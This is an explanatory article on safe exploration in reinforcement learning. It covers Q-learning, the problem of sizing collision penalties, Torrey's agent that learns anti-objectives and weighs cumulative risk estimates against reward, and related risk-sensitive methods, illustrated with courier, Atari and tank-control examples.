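# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with learned anti-objectives and cumulative risk estimates

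## The problem of learning by trial where some trials do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number that scores each outcome, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping this process from doing damage. A chess program can lose a million training games without harming anyone, but a robot learning to drive or a controller learning to run an industrial plant can wreck equipment or injure people before it has learned anything useful.

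### A courier among vans

In an example task, a simulated courier moves through a grid of streets, one cell at a time, from a depot to a customer, while vans drive through some of the cells. The *state* is everything the courier's next decision can depend on, which here is its own cell and the cells of the vans. The *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. After each move, the courier receives a *reward* of +10 for reaching the customer, −10 for colliding with a van, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one trip, which ends with a delivery or a collision, and the courier then starts again from the depot. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

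What the courier tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted. A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. If $r_t$ is the reward for move $t$, counting from zero, the return is

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the third move is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 at the start, and one on the seventh move about 5.3, so the courier has a reason to hurry. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so a collision on the seventh move counts for only −5.3, which creates a problem discussed below. Because the vans move unpredictably, the courier can only maximise its average return.

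Many methods reach a good policy by way of a *Q-function*, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move. When the courier takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

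The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action, add up to a newer estimate of the same quantity. The whole bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the step size α sets the fraction of that difference to add to the old estimate.

Suppose the courier stands at a kerb, its estimate for stepping east into the road is 4, and α is 0.5. It steps east, nothing happens, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 8. The fresher estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, the gap is 3.2, and the new value is 4 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6. On a later trip, the courier repeats the move in the same state, and a van hits it. The reward is −10 and the trip is over, so there is no future value to add. The gap is −10 − 5.6 = −15.6, and the estimate drops to −2.2. The courier now prefers any move with a higher estimate, but with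 this algorithm it could not have learned to do so before the collision.

### Why random moves are dangerous

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can get stuck in a poor habit, because it never tests the alternatives. The usual remedy is *ε-greedy exploration*, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the courier would have to keep stepping in front of vans.

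Suppose ε is 0.1 and the quickest route runs for eight cells beside a lane of solid traffic. One move in ten is random, and one random move in four leads into the lane, so the courier steps into traffic with probability 2.5% at each cell and about 18% over the eight. This holds even if the courier learned long ago that the lane is fatal, because random moves ignore its value estimates. Q-learning does not compensate for the random moves either, since its update assumes that the best action comes next. The cells beside the lane therefore keep the high values they would have if the courier never moved at random, and the route beside the traffic still looks best.

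García and Fernández (2015) observed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods also ignore the risk of an action. Setting ε to zero would not fix this, because an agent that does not yet know how its environment works cannot be sure what any action will do. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every interaction is therefore in a sense exploratory, including those that seem sensible.

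In a simulator, a harmful trial only lowers the score a little and forces a restart. The restart matters more than it seems to. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. This lets an algorithm try everything, because it can make up any loss later. The assumption fails for a car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

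In Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. It gets no second attempt, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Guaranteeing a good result in an irreversible world therefore requires something extra, and Plaut and colleagues sort the options into prior knowledge of the environment and outside help.

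### Three things that "safe" can mean

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". That "and/or" covers at least three different demands, which can be stated using a *cost*, a signal of harm kept separate from reward. Each collision has a cost of 1. Let $J_c(\pi_n)$ be the expected cost of the policy $\pi_n$ that the courier uses on trip n of N, and let d be the amount of cost its owner will tolerate.

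Someone who pays for repairs during training wants few failures, meaning a small total of $J_c(\pi_n)$ over all N trips. The buyer of the finished courier wants a safe final policy, $J_c(\pi_N) \le d$, and may not care if it collided ten thousand times in a simulator first. Meeting either requirement does not guarantee the other. For example, a courier can get through training almost unharmed because the vans happened to be elsewhere, and then go into service with a reckless policy. The strictest requirement is that $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every n, including the first trip.

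Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, treat this last demand as central. An agent may perform poorly while it learns, but it must stay within its safety budget in every episode. They prove that their algorithm keeps the agent within this budget with high probability, assuming, among other things, that the agent starts with a policy that is already safe, if not very good. The budget limits expected cost, so with d = 0.01, a courier that collides on about one trip in a hundred is still within it.

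*Primal-dual* methods penalize unsafe behavior and adjust the weight of the penalty during training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared one such method with two other algorithms, including the paper's own. The primal-dual method violated its constraints significantly during training with both initial penalty weights tested, while the other two stayed safe. It was also much slower to reach a safe policy from an unsafe start. Most of this difference would not be visible from the final policies alone.

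We cannot always demand d = 0, because knowledge removes only some dangers. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, found no general definition of risk, and proposed some. An *exploration risk* is a bad outcome that the agent has not yet explored enough to foresee, and it disappears with enough experience. A *domain risk* comes from the environment, where the same action in the same state can turn out well or badly. A pothole that is always in the same cell is an exploration risk for the courier. A van that runs a red light one time in fifty remains a risk however much the courier knows, though the courier can cross elsewhere.

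### Why one large penalty is an incomplete answer

Increasing the penalty for a collision, say by changing the reward from −10 to −1,000, is an obvious fix that leaves the algorithm unchanged, but it has no effect on the courier's behavior until after the first collision. The penalty enters the update only through r, and the courier receives that reward only when it collides. The larger penalty does change how the courier eventually behaves.

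Even then, if the courier keeps its estimates in a table, the collision corrects only one entry, and the same van one cell further north counts as a different state. The effect of the collision spreads to earlier states one move at a time. Because the update uses only the value of the best next action, the effect reaches an earlier state only when every action available in the later one is bad. If collisions are also rare, the courier has very few examples to learn from.

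The designer also has to guess the size of the penalty. Suppose a short route takes three moves and carries a 10% chance of a collision on the first, while a long route takes seven moves and is safe. With a penalty of p, the short route is worth 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1p, or 7.29 − 0.1p, and the long route is worth 5.31. At p = 10 the courier takes the short route, and a van hits it on one trip in ten. It takes the long route only if the penalty is about 20 or more. If the chance of a collision is 1%, the penalty has to be about 270 or more. The designer needs to know the odds of a collision to work out the penalty, but those odds are part of what the courier is there to discover.

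Setting the penalty too high is also a mistake. If the penalty is 10,000 and the first move of the long route carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, the value of that route falls below zero, and the courier does best to circle the depot forever.

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe exploration, with a similar example. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly, even after paying the fines. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that, in practice, experts in the application often have to find the right values for rewards and penalties.

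Theory can say how large a penalty is large enough, if someone supplies the right facts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats every unsafe state as a trap: once inside, the agent stays there and receives −C at each step. Let ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that stays safe collects at least $r_{\min}$ per step for ever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that makes a fatal move collects at most $r_{\max}$ per step until the harm arrives, say H steps later, and −C from then on. The fatal move ranks below the safe one whenever

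$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

For a courier with ordinary rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, the collision penalty C must exceed 1.1 if the collision comes one step after the mistake, 18.7 if it comes ten steps after, and 72 if it comes twenty steps after. The required penalty grows because discounting gives later collisions less weight, even when they are already certain, as when a courier enters a long alley and a van reverses in behind.

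A related theorem in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, under its assumptions, a finite penalty is always enough. The size needed depends on the rewards, the discount rate and the longest time that can pass before failure. That time is hard to know in an unexplored environment. Both results also describe an agent that has finished learning and acts on correct values. A large enough penalty can make the final policy safe, but it doesn't protect the courier, or anyone in its way, while the values are still wrong.

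### The problem as posed in 2016, and five kinds of answer

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) did much to establish safe exploration as a named problem in AI safety when they listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They asked how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. For example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Their wording implies weighing harm against benefit, which is different from, and less strict than, requiring a bound on harm to hold in every episode.

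"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) noted that engineers at the time mostly relied on hard-coded rules, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list would be too long to write. More sophisticated exploration would not obviously help, because a bad plan pursued coherently over many steps may do more harm than scattered random moves. The paper still offered some hope, since a little knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

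Amodei and colleagues described six lines of existing research: risk-sensitive criteria, expert demonstrations, exploration in simulation, exploration confined to regions known to be safe, oversight by a trusted policy, and human oversight. They also called for a suite of toy environments with pitfalls that a careful agent could foresee. *Safety Gym*, which Amodei co-wrote three years later, partly supplied one. Its simulated robots navigate through clutter and incur a cost, separate from the reward, each time they do something unsafe. When OpenAI released it, the company acknowledged that the field had not agreed on how to formalise the problem. By January 2026 there were many more methods, but Wendl and colleagues found that those with guarantees still often struggled with complex tasks, while those that scaled typically failed to keep the agent safe as it learned.

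Approaches to this problem fall into five kinds, and many systems combine them. An agent can learn which events cause failure (its anti-objectives, in one version) and subtract their estimated risk from the reward it expects. A designer can set a limit, which for OpenAI's car means choosing an acceptable collision rate and letting the algorithm increase the collision penalty until the car meets it. A system can override particular actions, as when the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues switches to a cautious fallback policy because the predicted harm would exceed the allowed limit. An agent can also maximise an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. Finally, an agent can learn without failing, from demonstrations, a simulator, or a mentor whom it asks for help in unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor in this way to overcome "Heaven or Hell".

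## An agent that learns what to pursue and what to avoid

In the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's character, Panama Joe, has to climb down to a key and then back up to a door without falling off a platform or touching a skull that rolls across the floor. The task is simple for a person to understand but very hard for a reinforcement-learning agent to learn, because Joe needs several hundred well-chosen actions to leave the room and random moves almost never produce them. The deep Q-learning system that first mastered many Atari games did not learn to complete this room.

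In *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, Torrey (2020) asked a colleague with no history of gaming to watch a video of the room and describe it. He reported that "the cowboy had to go get something and bring it up there". He probably could not have recalled any positions or moves, but he could have explained how to succeed. Most agents that learn from demonstrations instead learn to do what the demonstrator did in each situation. Torrey, of St. Lawrence University, built an agent that learns from a demonstration roughly what her colleague learned, a few facts about which events cause which others, and then practises the task by itself. She called the approach *Reasoning from Demonstration*. The programme of the ALA workshop on adaptive and learning agents, *ALA 2020* (2020), lists the paper among twelve long talks.

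Torrey mainly wanted her agent to learn faster in tasks where signals of success are rare. The agent is relevant to safe exploration because, as it practises, it also learns which events end in failure. It stores this knowledge separately from what it has learned about succeeding, and it consults both before each action.

### Objectives and anti-objectives

Torrey defines an *objective* as an interaction between objects that contributes to success in the task, and an *anti-objective* as an interaction that causes failure. Joe's objectives are to reach the key and then the door. His anti-objectives are touching the skull and falling, although a fall involves only Joe.

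Both terms refer to events, not places. "Joe touches the skull" describes the danger wherever the skull is, whereas a list of dangerous cells would be of little use because the skull keeps moving.

In Torrey's tasks, the environment signals only SUCCESS or FAILURE, and an attempt also ends if it reaches 10,000 actions. The agent generates all other rewards itself, once it has worked out what to aim for and what to avoid.

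An ordinary Q-function combines good and bad prospects in one number. If a courier earns +10 for a delivery and −10 for a collision, an estimate near zero could mean that neither is likely or that each has a 50% chance. Torrey's agent estimates good and bad prospects separately. She cites neurological evidence that human brains also process risks apart from rewards. The separation also has a practical advantage, because the agent can rank its actions by danger alone, as it does whenever it explores.

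### Turning a demonstration into a theory

Before learning starts, the designer gives the agent a way to perceive objects and events. Each object has a type, a location, a velocity and a region it occupies. An event is an interaction between one state and the next. It has a type such as "arrives" or "collides", an object that acts, and usually a second object that is acted on. An event's *template*, such as collides(Joe, Skull), records the types of the event and its objects, but not which particular objects took part.

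The agent's *theory* is a list of hypotheses of the form "cause → effect". Every cause is a template. An effect is SUCCESS, FAILURE or the appearance of a new object. The agent applies two rules to each transition it sees, first in the demonstration and later in its own practice:

1. When a template occurs for the first time, the agent adds a hypothesis that links it to each effect occurring at the same moment.
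2. When a cause occurs without its supposed effect, the agent deletes the hypothesis.

In the demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, Joe touches the key, which lets him open the door. The agent perceives this as a new object, Door+Key, and records arrives(Joe, Key) → Door+Key. When Joe reaches the door and leaves the room, the agent records arrives(Joe, Door+Key) → SUCCESS.

The deletion rule removes coincidences. Suppose a bird flies into view just as Joe touches the key. The agent would record that touching the key makes a bird appear, then delete that hypothesis the next time Joe touches the key and no bird appears. But a single counterexample is enough to delete any hypothesis, and the agent cannot restore it, because new hypotheses form only when a template occurs for the first time. The agent can therefore permanently lose a hypothesis about an interaction that causes failure only some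 of the time.

The more recent *PoE-World* (2025) builds a much richer model from a similarly small amount of footage. Its system takes a demonstration of under a minute and writes many small programs that together predict how games such as Montezuma's Revenge will unfold. The model can exceed 4,000 lines of code. Its predictions are probabilities, so it can represent an effect that only sometimes follows its cause. Torrey's theory cannot do that, but a handful of hypotheses is enough to tell her agent what to pursue and what to avoid.

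The agent finds an objective by reasoning backwards from SUCCESS. In Torrey's Courier task, a larger version of the delivery problem among vans, a courier must collect four packages and take them to a platform. The demonstration shows that a courier who reaches a package becomes a courier with one package, that a courier with one who reaches another becomes a courier with two, and so on, until a courier with four succeeds by reaching the platform. At the start of an attempt no courier with four packages exists, so the agent looks for the event that produces one, which is a courier with three reaching a package. No courier with three exists either, so the agent keeps searching backwards until it finds an event that is possible right away, which is the empty-handed courier reaching any of the four packages. The agent picks the package with the shortest path.

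For anti-objectives, the agent builds no such chain and only checks which templates the theory links directly to FAILURE and which of those could happen with the objects now present. If opening a gate let out a dangerous dog, the agent would treat contact with the dog as an anti-objective once the dog was out, but it would not trace the danger back to the gate.

A successful demonstration contains no failures, so the theory learned from it contains no anti-objectives. Joe's agent therefore begins practice with no hypothesis about the skull. The first time Joe touches it, the template is new and FAILURE occurs at the same moment, so the agent adds collides(Joe, Skull) → FAILURE. The agent has to lose a life to learn this, unless the designer includes a failure in the demonstration, as Torrey did in one of her four tasks.

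Even then, the agent learns only that a certain event is bad. The demonstration updates the theory and the map but none of the Q-functions, so the agent needs further experience to learn which actions lead to that event.

### One Q-function for each kind of event

The agent keeps a separate Q-function for every template, and each starts at zero. A Q-function takes as input only the velocities of the objects involved and, where there are two, the position of one relative to the other. For a collision between the courier and a van, an input might be "the van is two cells to the east and moving west". This input omits the packages and all the other vans.

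The courier therefore applies what it learns from one van to every van with the same relative position and movement, anywhere in the grid, which it could not do with a plain table of values.

Torrey's definition of types limits this sharing. An empty-handed courier and a courier with one package are different types, so colliding with a van is a different template for each. The agent has to discover separately for each number of packages that collisions cause failure, and it builds a new Q-function from scratch each time.

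The agent rewards itself for progress toward an objective. If a step brings the two objects closer by a distance δ, the reward is δ, and completing the objective adds a bonus of 100. Straight-line distance would be misleading because Joe's only route to the key nearly circles the room. The agent therefore keeps a map of which regions connect and finds the shortest path through them with Dijkstra's algorithm. If the key is several regions away, the agent's immediate goal is the first crossing point on the path, which Torrey calls a checkpoint. Entering the right region adds the bonus of 100, and entering a wrong one subtracts 100.

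The reward for an anti-objective does not depend on distance. The agent gives itself −100 when the anti-objective occurs and 0 after each step that leaves it still possible. It then applies the ordinary Q-learning update, with step size α = 0.1 and discount factor γ = 0.9.

Suppose the courier stands next to a van, moves into it, and the attempt ends. There is no future value to add, so the update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards −100. The estimate goes from 0 to −10. After the same action in the same relative position ends in a second collision, it is −10 + 0.1 × (−100 + 10) = −19. After n such updates it is

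$$Q_n = -100\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

which is about −65 after ten and passes −90 after 22. Torrey's pseudocode adds one more collision to the count. The agent lists its anti-objectives before it acts, so the collision that first reveals the danger adds a hypothesis to the theory but leaves the Q-function at zero.

As in any Q-learning, danger spreads back to an earlier move only when every action that follows it looks bad. Suppose a van is about to hit the courier in an alley whatever the courier does, and the estimates for all the actions available there have reached −100. The estimate for stepping into the alley then moves towards 0.9 × (−100) = −90, and the estimate for an action one move earlier that leads unavoidably there tends towards −81. The estimate therefore reflects the harm that would remain if the agent did its best to escape from then on. An action that the courier has never tried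 also has an estimate of zero, so an untested exit looks as good as a real one.

### Weighing risk against reward

When the agent has to act, it looks at every anti-objective that is possible in the current state, reverses the sign of each Q-value, and adds them up. If k runs over those anti-objectives and $s_k$ is the relative state for each, the *cumulative risk estimate* for action a is

$$\text{risk}(a) = \sum_k -Q_k(s_k, a)$$

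Suppose two vans are near the courier. Moving north has a Q-value of −3 for the first van and −10 for the second, for a total risk of 13. Moving east has values of 0 and −5, for a total risk of 5. This total is a score, not a probability, and it can misjudge the danger when several hazards are close together.

The agent then does one of two things. With a small probability ε it explores, by finding the actions with the lowest risk and choosing among them at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value of

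$$\text{reward}(a) - \beta \cdot \text{risk}(a)$$

where reward(a) is the Q-value for the current objective and β is the *risk weight*.

Unlike ordinary ε-greedy exploration, this rule cannot send the courier into a lane of traffic at random if another move has a lower estimated risk. Exploration ignores β and reward, so even a tiny difference in risk rules an action out. The protection depends on the risk estimates, which are all zero before the first failures. Until then, every action counts as one of the safest, and the agent explores as recklessly as any other. The probability ε starts at 0.1 for each objective and shrinks by 1% each time the agent completes that objective, until it reaches a floor of 0.01 after about 230 completions.

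The risk weight β starts at 100. At that level, safety has almost absolute priority. A single update after a collision leaves a risk of 10, which costs the action 1,000 points, while in Courier the reward estimate for an action is around 100 at most. Each time the agent chooses an action by the formula, β falls by 1%. After n such choices, it is

$$\beta = 100 \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

Suppose the courier has two options, one with an estimated reward of 60 and a risk of 5, and the other with a reward of 50 and no risk. The risky option scores higher when 60 − 5β exceeds 50, so when β is below 2. Numbers of this size would be normal in Courier. On open ground, if each step changes the distance by one, the fully trained reward estimate is about 58 for walking straight to a package seven cells away and about 47 for stepping back one cell first.

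| Choices made by the formula | β | Score of the risky option | Score of the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −440 | 50 |
| 100 | 36.6 | −123 | 50 |
| 200 | 13.4 | −7 | 50 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 35.5 | 50 |
| 390 | 1.98 | 50.1 | 50 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 56.7 | 50 |

The choice reverses after 390 actions. β returns to 100 if the agent completes the objective before then, or when it reaches a checkpoint. Exploratory actions don't change β. Each objective has its own β, so a courier that has spent a long time failing to reach a package can still be fully cautious when it turns to the platform.

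The weight falls so that a large penalty doesn't keep the courier circling the depot forever. Torrey describes the agent as tolerating more risk the longer it pursues an objective without completing it. Her pseudocode doesn't reset the weight at the start of a new attempt, so this tolerance carries over. If a van hits the courier when β is 3, the next attempt at the same objective begins with β at 3, and an agent that keeps failing tolerates more and more risk until it succeeds.

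### Results in four tasks

Torrey tested the agent in four environments, using the same nine parameter settings in all of them and a single demonstration for each. Every learning curve she reports comes from ten agents.

The smallest task, Taxi, is a standard test in which a taxi on a 5×5 grid picks up a passenger at one corner and delivers them to another. It has 500 states, and an ordinary Q-learner needs about 100,000 actions to master it. Torrey compared her agent with two other kinds that use demonstrations. The first group imitated the demonstrator in every state that the demonstration covered and used Q-learning elsewhere. The second group divided the task into a pickup and a dropoff and imitated within each part. An existing algorithm can discover this division from statistics, but in 100 trials of up to 32 demonstrations it found the right one 72 times, after an average of 12 demonstrations.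 Torrey gave the second group the correct division rather than requiring them to discover it.

Her own agents still converged in about 2% of the time. She attributes most of the difference to the distance rewards the agents generate for themselves. The comparison has no bearing on safety, because none of the six hypotheses the agents form in Taxi has FAILURE as its effect, so the agents had no anti-objectives and their risk estimates stayed at zero.

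Courier is the first task in which the agent has something to avoid. Its 35×35 grid has four packages and 20 moving vehicles in random places, with more than 10³⁵ possible starting states. In Torrey's demonstration, the courier collects the two packages on one side, then the two on the other, and delivers all four together. The agents learned on their own that collisions with vehicles cause failure. They converged in fewer than 100,000 actions, about as many as the ordinary Q-learner needed for Taxi, which has 500 states. They also tended to discover that a courier can deliver fewer than four packages at a time, and some developed strategies not shown in the demonstration.

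This is strong evidence that breaking a task into objectives makes a huge environment manageable, but much weaker evidence about how well the agent handles risk, because no other agent attempted Courier. The method that divides tasks statistically could not handle so many states, and Torrey judged that no other demonstration-based method was more suitable than that one.

In Ms. Pacman, ghosts chase the player through a maze, and eating one of four power-pellets makes the ghosts edible for a short time. Torrey defined success as catching an edible ghost, which is possible up to 16 times in an attempt, and failure as running into a regular one. In her short demonstration, Ms. Pacman ate a pellet in the lower left corner and stayed there until an edible ghost ran into her and, a little later, a regular ghost caught her. The agents therefore started practice with a complete theory, including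 the anti-objective, but only a partial map. They found about 60% of the maze's 36 corridors and about 80% of the connections between them on their own.

Within a few hundred thousand actions, the agents averaged about eight catches per attempt, or about 5,600 points on the first level. An earlier agent, heavily engineered to score well on that level, earned about 3,800. Torrey warns against reading too much into comparisons with other Ms. Pacman agents, since most of them aim for points over many levels. The task would have been a good test of whether demonstrating a failure helps the agent avoid failures of its own, but Torrey did not run it with a demonstration that omitted the failure.

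The agents took far longer to learn the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, reaching a success rate of about 90% after about 25 million actions. Torrey attributes much of that time to jumps and falls, during which Joe's actions have no effect. The demonstration gave the agents a complete map, but they had to learn both causes of failure, the skull and falling, by practice. Torrey delayed the start of each game by a random number of frames, up to 400, so that the skull could be anywhere on its patrol when Joe arrived.

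She also ended each attempt when Joe lost a life, which is a stricter test than usual because most agents are allowed to use all five lives. The skull disappears after one collision, so an agent with lives left can lose one to clear the way. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2017) describes an earlier agent that earned bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. After picking up its first key, it lost a life instead of walking back, and reappeared at the starting point, much closer to the doors, with the key. A good score in a game with several lives therefore doesn't rule out a policy that relies on dying.

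Torrey compares her result with that of Roderick and colleagues, who also tested an agent with a single life. Their agent has two levels. The upper level plans using a summary of the game provided by an experimenter, including Joe's location, the number of keys he holds and the doors he has unlocked. The lower level is a neural network that takes the screen as input and learns to carry out each step of the plan. It receives a reward of 1 for bringing about the intended change and 0 for anything else, so it gets the same reward for losing a life as for walking to the wrong place.

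Torrey reports that this agent, whose lower level had no separate estimate of danger, peaked at an average of about 300 points after about 50 million frames. Taking the key is worth 100 points and leaving the room 300, so the 90% success rate of the agent with risk estimates amounts to at least 360. But that agent's 25 million actions of four frames each come to 100 million frames, twice as many, if both papers count frames in the same way. Torrey calls the results comparable and suggests that a good division of the task may matter more than a sophisticated learning algorithm. It is hard to credit the risk estimates with getting Joe past the skull when an agent without them did nearly as well.

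None of the experiments isolates the effect of the risk term. The obvious test would be to run the same agent with β fixed at zero and exploration open to all actions, and count how often each version fails in training. Torrey reports learning curves, which show how quickly the agents come to succeed, but she does not report this ablation or compare the agent's failures with those of any other agent. We therefore cannot tell from her results how much safer the agent's exploration became.

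Each curve for Montezuma's Revenge covers 100,000 attempts. The success rate levels off at about 90%, so an agent would fail roughly 10,000 times even if it performed at its best from the first attempt. These agents would have failed more often, because they began without knowing that the skull was dangerous. That many failures is acceptable in an emulator, but this method alone would not be enough for a robot that had to break itself thousands of times to learn.

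### What the designer has to supply

The agent finds its own causes and effects, but only among the objects and events it can perceive, which Torrey supplied by hand. In the Atari games, her software identifies objects by their colors. She also drew the regions, which are rectangles based on the walls in Taxi and Courier, the corridors of the maze in Ms. Pacman, and the platforms, ladders, floor and rope in Montezuma's Revenge. She limited each Q-function's inputs to relative position and velocity, and she defined success and failure for each task.

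Torrey argues that describing things in terms of objects is the most intuitive kind of engineering to ask of a designer, because people perceive objects with little effort. She also notes that progress in computer vision could eventually automate this work. The choice of events is particularly important for safety, though, because an agent can only learn to avoid events it can detect. If Torrey had not included falling in the list of events, Joe's agent would have seen FAILURE at the bottom of each fall with no event to associate it with. It would have formed no anti-objective, and its risk estimate for stepping off a platform would have stayed at zero however many times Joe died.

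The choice of object types matters just as much. Torrey's software treats regular and edible ghosts as different types, so the agent can learn to flee from one and chase the other. In Torrey's demonstration the edible ghost came first. If both types had been labeled "ghost", the agent would have recorded that contact causes success, then deleted that hypothesis when the regular ghost caught Ms. Pacman. It would not have recorded that contact causes failure, because the template was no longer new. The agent would then have had no reason to chase or avoid ghosts.

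## Other agents that subtract learned danger from reward

Torrey's experiments did not show whether learning danger separately from reward makes an agent safer. Several other agents use the same idea, and some provide more direct evidence for it. The best argument for the idea is that reward and danger may need different treatment. A designer may want to discount future rewards but not future injuries, assume the worst about the agent's later moves, remember accidents for longer than successes, or give danger more weight while the agent is inexperienced. With a single Q-function, any change to how penalties are handled also applies to rewards.

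### Danger as a probability

In a chemical plant, the return might be the yield, and too much pressure might cause an explosion. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) argued in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that it seems inappropriate to count an explosion that could kill people as lost yield. A large penalty would usually make the agent avoid explosions, but nobody could tell from the resulting Q-values how likely an explosion was.

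Geibel and Wysotzki instead mark certain states as *error states*, which end the episode. They define the risk of a state s under a policy π as the probability of reaching one:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{the agent reaches an error state} \mid \text{it starts in } s \text{ and follows } \pi)$$

An agent can learn this probability much as it learns return. It receives a cost of 1 if the episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Each episode's costs then add up to either 1 or 0, so the average total across episodes is the probability of failure. If a courier's risk in some state is 0.05, it collides on average on one trip in 20 from there, whether after two moves or 200.

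The agent ranks its actions by

$$\xi\, Q(s,a) - \text{risk}(s,a)$$

where ξ is the weight on value. Dividing by ξ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives Torrey's formula, with β = 1/ξ. Learning starts at ξ = 0, where the agent ignores reward and looks for the least dangerous policy. If even this policy exceeds the owner's limit d, no policy can meet the limit. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, lets the policy settle after each one, and stops when the risk in some state passes d. Torrey's agent also starts out cautious and relaxes, but it relaxes because it is failing to make progress, and no limit stops it.

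Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the method on a 6×6 grid with error states along two edges. One goal was next to these edges and the other was in the far corner, and 21% of moves went in the wrong direction. They set the risk limit, d, at 0.13. A policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46 but left two cells over the limit. The least dangerous policy kept every cell within the limit, and its value was 0.442, only about 4% lower. The algorithm found a policy between the two that also kept every cell within the limit.

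Their second test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller should keep the outflow close to 0.8 while random inflows raise and lower the tank level, and it fails if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75 at any of 16 steps. This task shows that a controller can be dangerous even when its return is predictable. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets a perfect return with no variance, but even with average inflows the level would climb to 0.74, so a little extra inflow would cause a failure.

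When Geibel and Wysotzki allowed failure in 10% of runs, the learned controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.020, against 0.048 for an earlier solution from optimisation theory. Some of this advantage came from observing the tank level, whereas the earlier solution fixed all its outflows in advance. A learned controller that also fixed its outflows in advance did worse than the earlier solution, at 0.062. These figures describe finished controllers, and Geibel and Wysotzki did not report how often the controllers failed while learning.

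They also showed that if the agent discounts risk at the same rate as reward, a separate risk function makes no difference to the best policy, because maximising the weighted score is equivalent to adding a fixed penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. A weight of 0.64, for example, corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6. The separate function is still useful for finding the right penalty, because it measures how much risk remains at each setting. If the two discount rates differ, the equivalence no longer holds and learning is not guaranteed to converge. The policy may then oscillate, although it settled in the grid world.

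### What the agent does after a risky move

How dangerous a move is depends on what the agent does next. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent estimates the danger of a move if it keeps following its current policy. Each of Torrey's Q-functions for danger estimates the danger if the agent does its best to escape. Suppose a courier can step into a cell from which one of the four moves hits a van and the other three lead to safety. With Torrey's penalty of 100 and γ = 0.9, the learned danger of stepping into the cell is zero, because the courier can then choose a safe move.

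An agent could instead assume the worst, which would put the danger at 0.9 × 100 = 90. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) argued that best-case predictions don't always lead to the safest behavior. Their algorithm, *MaxPain*, makes worst-case predictions of punishment alongside the usual best-case predictions of reward, then scales the two and combines them in one policy. They found that MaxPain made early exploration much safer in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill.

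*Object Focused Q-learning for Autonomous Agents* (Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz, 2013) considered worst-case predictions and rejected them for its own agent. In one test task, a version of the video game *Space Invaders*, a ship shoots at descending enemies that drop bombs on it. In the worst case, a distant bomb is as dangerous as a close one, because both could hit the ship. A best-case prediction shows no danger from a bomb until the ship can no longer dodge it, but by the time the ship needs to dodge, a second bomb may be blocking the way.

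Cobo and colleagues therefore estimate what would happen if the agent moved at random. For the courier, this gives a danger of 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, roughly the danger of ignoring the object. Their agent learns two Q-functions for each class of object, one for the best policy and one for random moves. Like Torrey's agent, it applies what it learns from one object to all others of the same class.

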